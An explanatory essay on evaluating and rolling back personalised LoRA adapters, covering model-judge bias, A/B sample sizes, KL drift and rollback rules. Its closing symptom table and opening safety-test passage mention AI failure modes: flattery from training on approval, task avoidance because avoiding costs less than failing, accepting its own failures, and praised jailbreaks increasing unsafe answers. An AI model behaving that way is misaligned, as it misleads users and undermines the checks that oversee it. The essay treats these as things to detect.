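The safety test needs requests that the model should refuse and similar-looking ones that it should answer, since an adapter can make the model refuse too little or too much. It should also include questions asked from two opposing points of view, to detect flattery. Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A test with no failures isn't conclusive, since a small sample can miss a rare fault.

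### Why a model judge can miss a real fix

A simple program can check whether a note says "3 April", but not whether it sounds friendly. Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE-1 do both poorly, so developers often use a model to judge which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) found that such models often pick the answer that still contains the error.

A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, each revised 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the issue, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

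| Real conversations | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issues fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the issue | 215 | 274 |
| In those cases, judge preferred the fixed answer | 34.0% | 54.0% |
| In those cases, judge preferred the unfixed answer | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| In those cases, judge called a tie | 3.3% | 5.5% |

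Across all the real conversations, the judge also preferred the revisions made without feedback, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one. This preference could be reasonable when both revisions fixed the issue and the one made without feedback was better written. The last three rows rule out this explanation if the labels for fixed and unfixed answers are right.

The researchers repeated the comparison on answers to 500 technical prompts, in which they had planted errors. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. When only one revision had fixed the error, the judge chose it in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.8% for the small one.

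When the original and damaged answers differed only in these errors, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did less well when the two answers also differed in wording, layout and detail.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose that a model has trouble judging what it can't improve by itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model, Qwen3-8B, in which only one revision had fixed the planted error. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and in 72.2% where it had needed the feedback. Their proposal would also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Qwen3-8B's revisions better than Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini 3.1 Pro can often easily fix errors that Qwen3-8B can't, but it is more likely to fail on the errors that Gemini 3 Flash can't fix.

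The drop of 15.5 points supports their explanation but seems too small to account for a score of 34%. A preference for style probably contributes. Models changed tone and formatting more when they revised without feedback, and changed content more when they had it. In another experiment, the large model revised its answer without feedback, then revised it again with or without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred that version 34.2% of the time.

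The figures for real conversations also depend on weak labels. When human annotators checked which revisions had fixed the issue, their agreement with the model's labels had a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for 63 usable samples from real conversations. The formula for kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the person and the model each label 80% of revisions as fixed, they agree by chance 68% of the time, so a kappa of 0.24 means they actually agree about 76% of the time. One likely reason the kappa is low is that real complaints, such as "That's wrong", often don't contain the right answer, so a labeller has little to check.

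Such labelling errors could easily distort the 34% figure. Suppose both revisions really fixed the issue in 700 of the 1,000 cases, and the labels wrongly mark 10% of fixed revisions as unfixed. Then 63 of those cases (700 × 0.9 × 0.1) would be labelled as fixed only with feedback, and the judge wouldn't necessarily be wrong to prefer the revision made without feedback. The 54.6% for planted errors is therefore more reliable, but it is still poor for a judge that has to decide whether an update goes ahead.

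If the 34% figure held in a release test, 100 genuine fixes would give the new adapter about 34 wins and 63 losses, and the developer would reject an update that had worked. The tenant's note would be especially hard to judge from the ambiguous "03/04" alone. A better test gives the judge the user's correction and asks whether the new note follows it. The high agreement on planted errors came from a similar check, in which the model was also given the intended fix. A separate question can cover tone.

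### How many conversations a trial needs

An update that passes these tests can still fail with real users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. The same approach suits a new adapter, but a trial with fewer conversations can detect only larger effects.

Cursor reported a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups in its A/B test, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rate or specify whether the fall is relative. Suppose 10% of follow-ups are dissatisfied, and the fall is relative, so the new rate is 9.687%. The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

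n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the versions are equally good, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.09687, n is about 142,000.

The number is so large because the two rates differ by only 0.313 percentage points, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed. The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If each user contributes ten conversations, with a correlation of 0.05 between conversations from the same user, each group needs about 45% more, or 206,000.

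If a service with a million conversations a day gives each version 10% of them, it can collect the original 142,000 conversations per group in a day and a half. At 30 conversations a day, the tenant would need 26 years to fill both groups. Comparing 800 conversations before an update with 800 after it would take almost two months and would reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise in the complaint rate from 10% to nearly 15%. By then she might also be asking for different things.

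Her phone therefore needs a fixed personal test set. It might hold 20 requests based on her corrections, 20 ordinary tasks the assistant already does well, and 20 safety requests. Both adapters answer all 60 while the phone is charging. She confirms each expected answer once. After that, she reviews an answer only if an update changes it in a way that a program can't check. The phone should never train on these requests and should replace any that become outdated.

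A fixed test set loses some of its value with repeated use. If the phone compares two equally good adapters every night at the 5% level, it has up to a 79% chance of finding at least one false improvement in 30 nights. The phone can add a few fresh corrections each month and test adapters on them before they enter the training data, which gives an independent check.

A short trial on the phone can still catch an update that fails badly. Suppose the new adapter handles six of the day's 30 exchanges, and the phone restores the old one after four complaints. If the new adapter is no worse than usual and draws complaints in 17% of exchanges, the chance of a rollback is less than 1%. If it has collapsed and draws complaints in 80% of exchanges, there is a 90% chance that the phone will restore the old adapter that day. This works only if the tenant complains, so the phone should also count unfinished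 tasks.

### Measuring drift without right answers

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested a check that needs no correct answers. They trained three models of about 1 billion parameters on central-bank statements, then science questions, then arithmetic, with 500 examples of each. All the training went into one LoRA adapter, without replay. After each stage, they tested the model on all three subjects and ran it on a fixed set of reference prompts that it never trained on.

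For each reference prompt, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the original model. They used three measures:

- KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved from the original ones.
- Entropy shows how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.
- Margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, so a small margin means the model barely favours its first choice.

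The table gives average accuracy on all three subjects and the KL divergence after each stage. The starting accuracies follow from the gains that Paula and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | After statements | After science | After arithmetic | KL after each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 52.2% | 43.8% | 32.0% | 3.0, 3.7, 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 0.5, 0.4, 3.3 |
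| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 53.7% | 57.8% | 48.5% | 0.5, 0.7, 3.8 |

After the first stage, the models had similar accuracy, but Gemma had drifted about six times as far as the others on the reference prompts. It later lost the most accuracy, so in this case drift gave an early warning that the accuracy scores didn't. By the end, Gemma's margin had also fallen by 7.8, so the typical ratio between its two highest probabilities had shrunk by a factor of about 2,400.

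The arithmetic examples did the most harm. They raised every model's KL divergence more than the other subjects did, whether arithmetic came first or last. In the original order, the arithmetic stage lowered all three models' arithmetic scores by 11 to 21 points. The training answers contained only the final number, which may have taught the models to skip the working, though Paula and colleagues didn't test this. A correction that gives only the right result could have the same effect on an assistant that needs to reason first.

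Across 18 checkpoints from both training orders, those with greater KL divergence tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.683). The correlation was −0.847 in the original order but only −0.286 in the reverse order, which could easily be chance with nine checkpoints. All 18 checkpoints come from three models, so they amount to far fewer than 18 independent tests.

The results don't provide a KL limit for deciding when to restore an old adapter. A limit of 3 would have stopped Gemma after the first stage, even though its accuracy had risen by 12 points. It would also have rejected Qwen's last update, which lowered average accuracy by only two points. Paula and colleagues leave automatic restoration to future work.

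On the tenant's phone, a sudden rise in drift is a good reason to run the full test set. Measuring drift takes little compute because the model reads each prompt without writing an answer. But the measurement covers only the first token of the answer, so it could miss a note that still begins with "Dear" but later gives the wrong date.

### Watching the release and restoring the old adapter

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage release for ordinary prediction models. The new model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old one stays in memory and makes predictions for comparison. The system restores the old model if the new model's accuracy is lower than the old one's by more than a set margin, if the incoming data looks corrupted, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. It also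 restores the old model if the labels needed for the comparison don't arrive in time.

To keep its place, the new model must be clearly better on the cases that only one model gets right:

z = (new model's wins − old model's wins) / √(all such cases)

The new model stays if z ≥ 1, a lenient standard. For example, 60 wins to 40 gives a z of 2, so the new model stays, but 52 to 48 gives a z of 0.4, so the old model is restored.

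Dropping the two-stage trial improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams when one round of retraining counted the same as one wrong prediction. With the standard settings, the two stages take 3,700 cases, during which an outdated model may still be making many of the predictions. For the tenant, 3,700 exchanges would take four months. However, the experiments counted all wrong predictions equally, and a model that encourages someone to stop paying rent does more damage than one misclassified record. A short trial with strict limits on serious failures is a reasonable compromise.

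The developer can watch for complaints, but some failures produce few of them. In one of Kongsilp's customer-service runs, the model went from completing 17% of practice tasks to under 1%, while the number of turns it took per conversation rose from about 15 to 22. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for unusual refusals, leaks of private data and abnormal patterns of tool calls. The logs also contain private data, so the developer has to remove sensitive details and restrict access.

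Disagreement between the old and new versions is a poor reason to restore the old one. If the tenant has just taught her assistant to write the day first, the new version should disagree with the old one about every date. When they have no labels, Sadeghian and colleagues abandon a new model only if it often disagrees with the old one and gives the same answer to everything, while the old model's answers still vary. This rule would reject a new model that answers every request with the same apology.

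Restoring the adapter takes only a moment on a phone, compared with the day that OpenAI needed for GPT-4o.

The phone must also set aside the examples from the failed round. Otherwise the same false accept stays in the buffer and can damage the restored adapter the next night. Sadeghian and colleagues pause retraining after a rollback. If corrupted data caused the problem, the pause lasts until 200 cases in a row are clean or a time limit expires. If the new model was simply worse, training can resume sooner if the old model's performance drops sharply. On a phone, the pause could last until someone has read the suspect examples.

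The same symptom can have several causes, so the table lists a likely one and a quick first check:

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden collapse after one round | A false accept among very few examples | Read every example from that round, especially polite farewells |
| Slow fade over several weeks | Few new examples and too much repetition, perhaps made worse by old preference pairs | Compare with the best earlier adapter and count how often each example repeats |
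| Fast improvement followed by decline | The model is accepting its own failures | Have a person check 20 accepted answers |
| Rising agreement with users | Training on approval | Ask the same question from two opposing points of view |
| Fewer attempted tasks, with a steady or higher success rate | Avoiding a task costs less than failing at it | Count attempts, and sort discarded exchanges by reason |
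| Longer conversations and fewer finished tasks | Thanks for failed work in the training data | Check the actual outcome of accepted exchanges |
| One subject improves while others get worse | Too many examples from that subject | Count training examples by subject |
| More answers to unsafe requests | Praised jailbreaks, or repeated training on the model's own answers | Run the safety requests with the adapter on and off |
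| High test scores, but the same complaints | Test requests too similar to the training examples | Test corrections made after the last training round |
| Fewer complaints, but a lower score from the model judge | The judge misses the fixes or prefers a different style | Give the judge each correction and ask whether the answer follows it |
| Large drift with steady test scores | A change in format or in how answers begin | Read the answers to the reference prompts |
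| The same fault returns after a rollback | The bad example or a synthetic variant is still in the buffer | Search the buffer and archive before training again |
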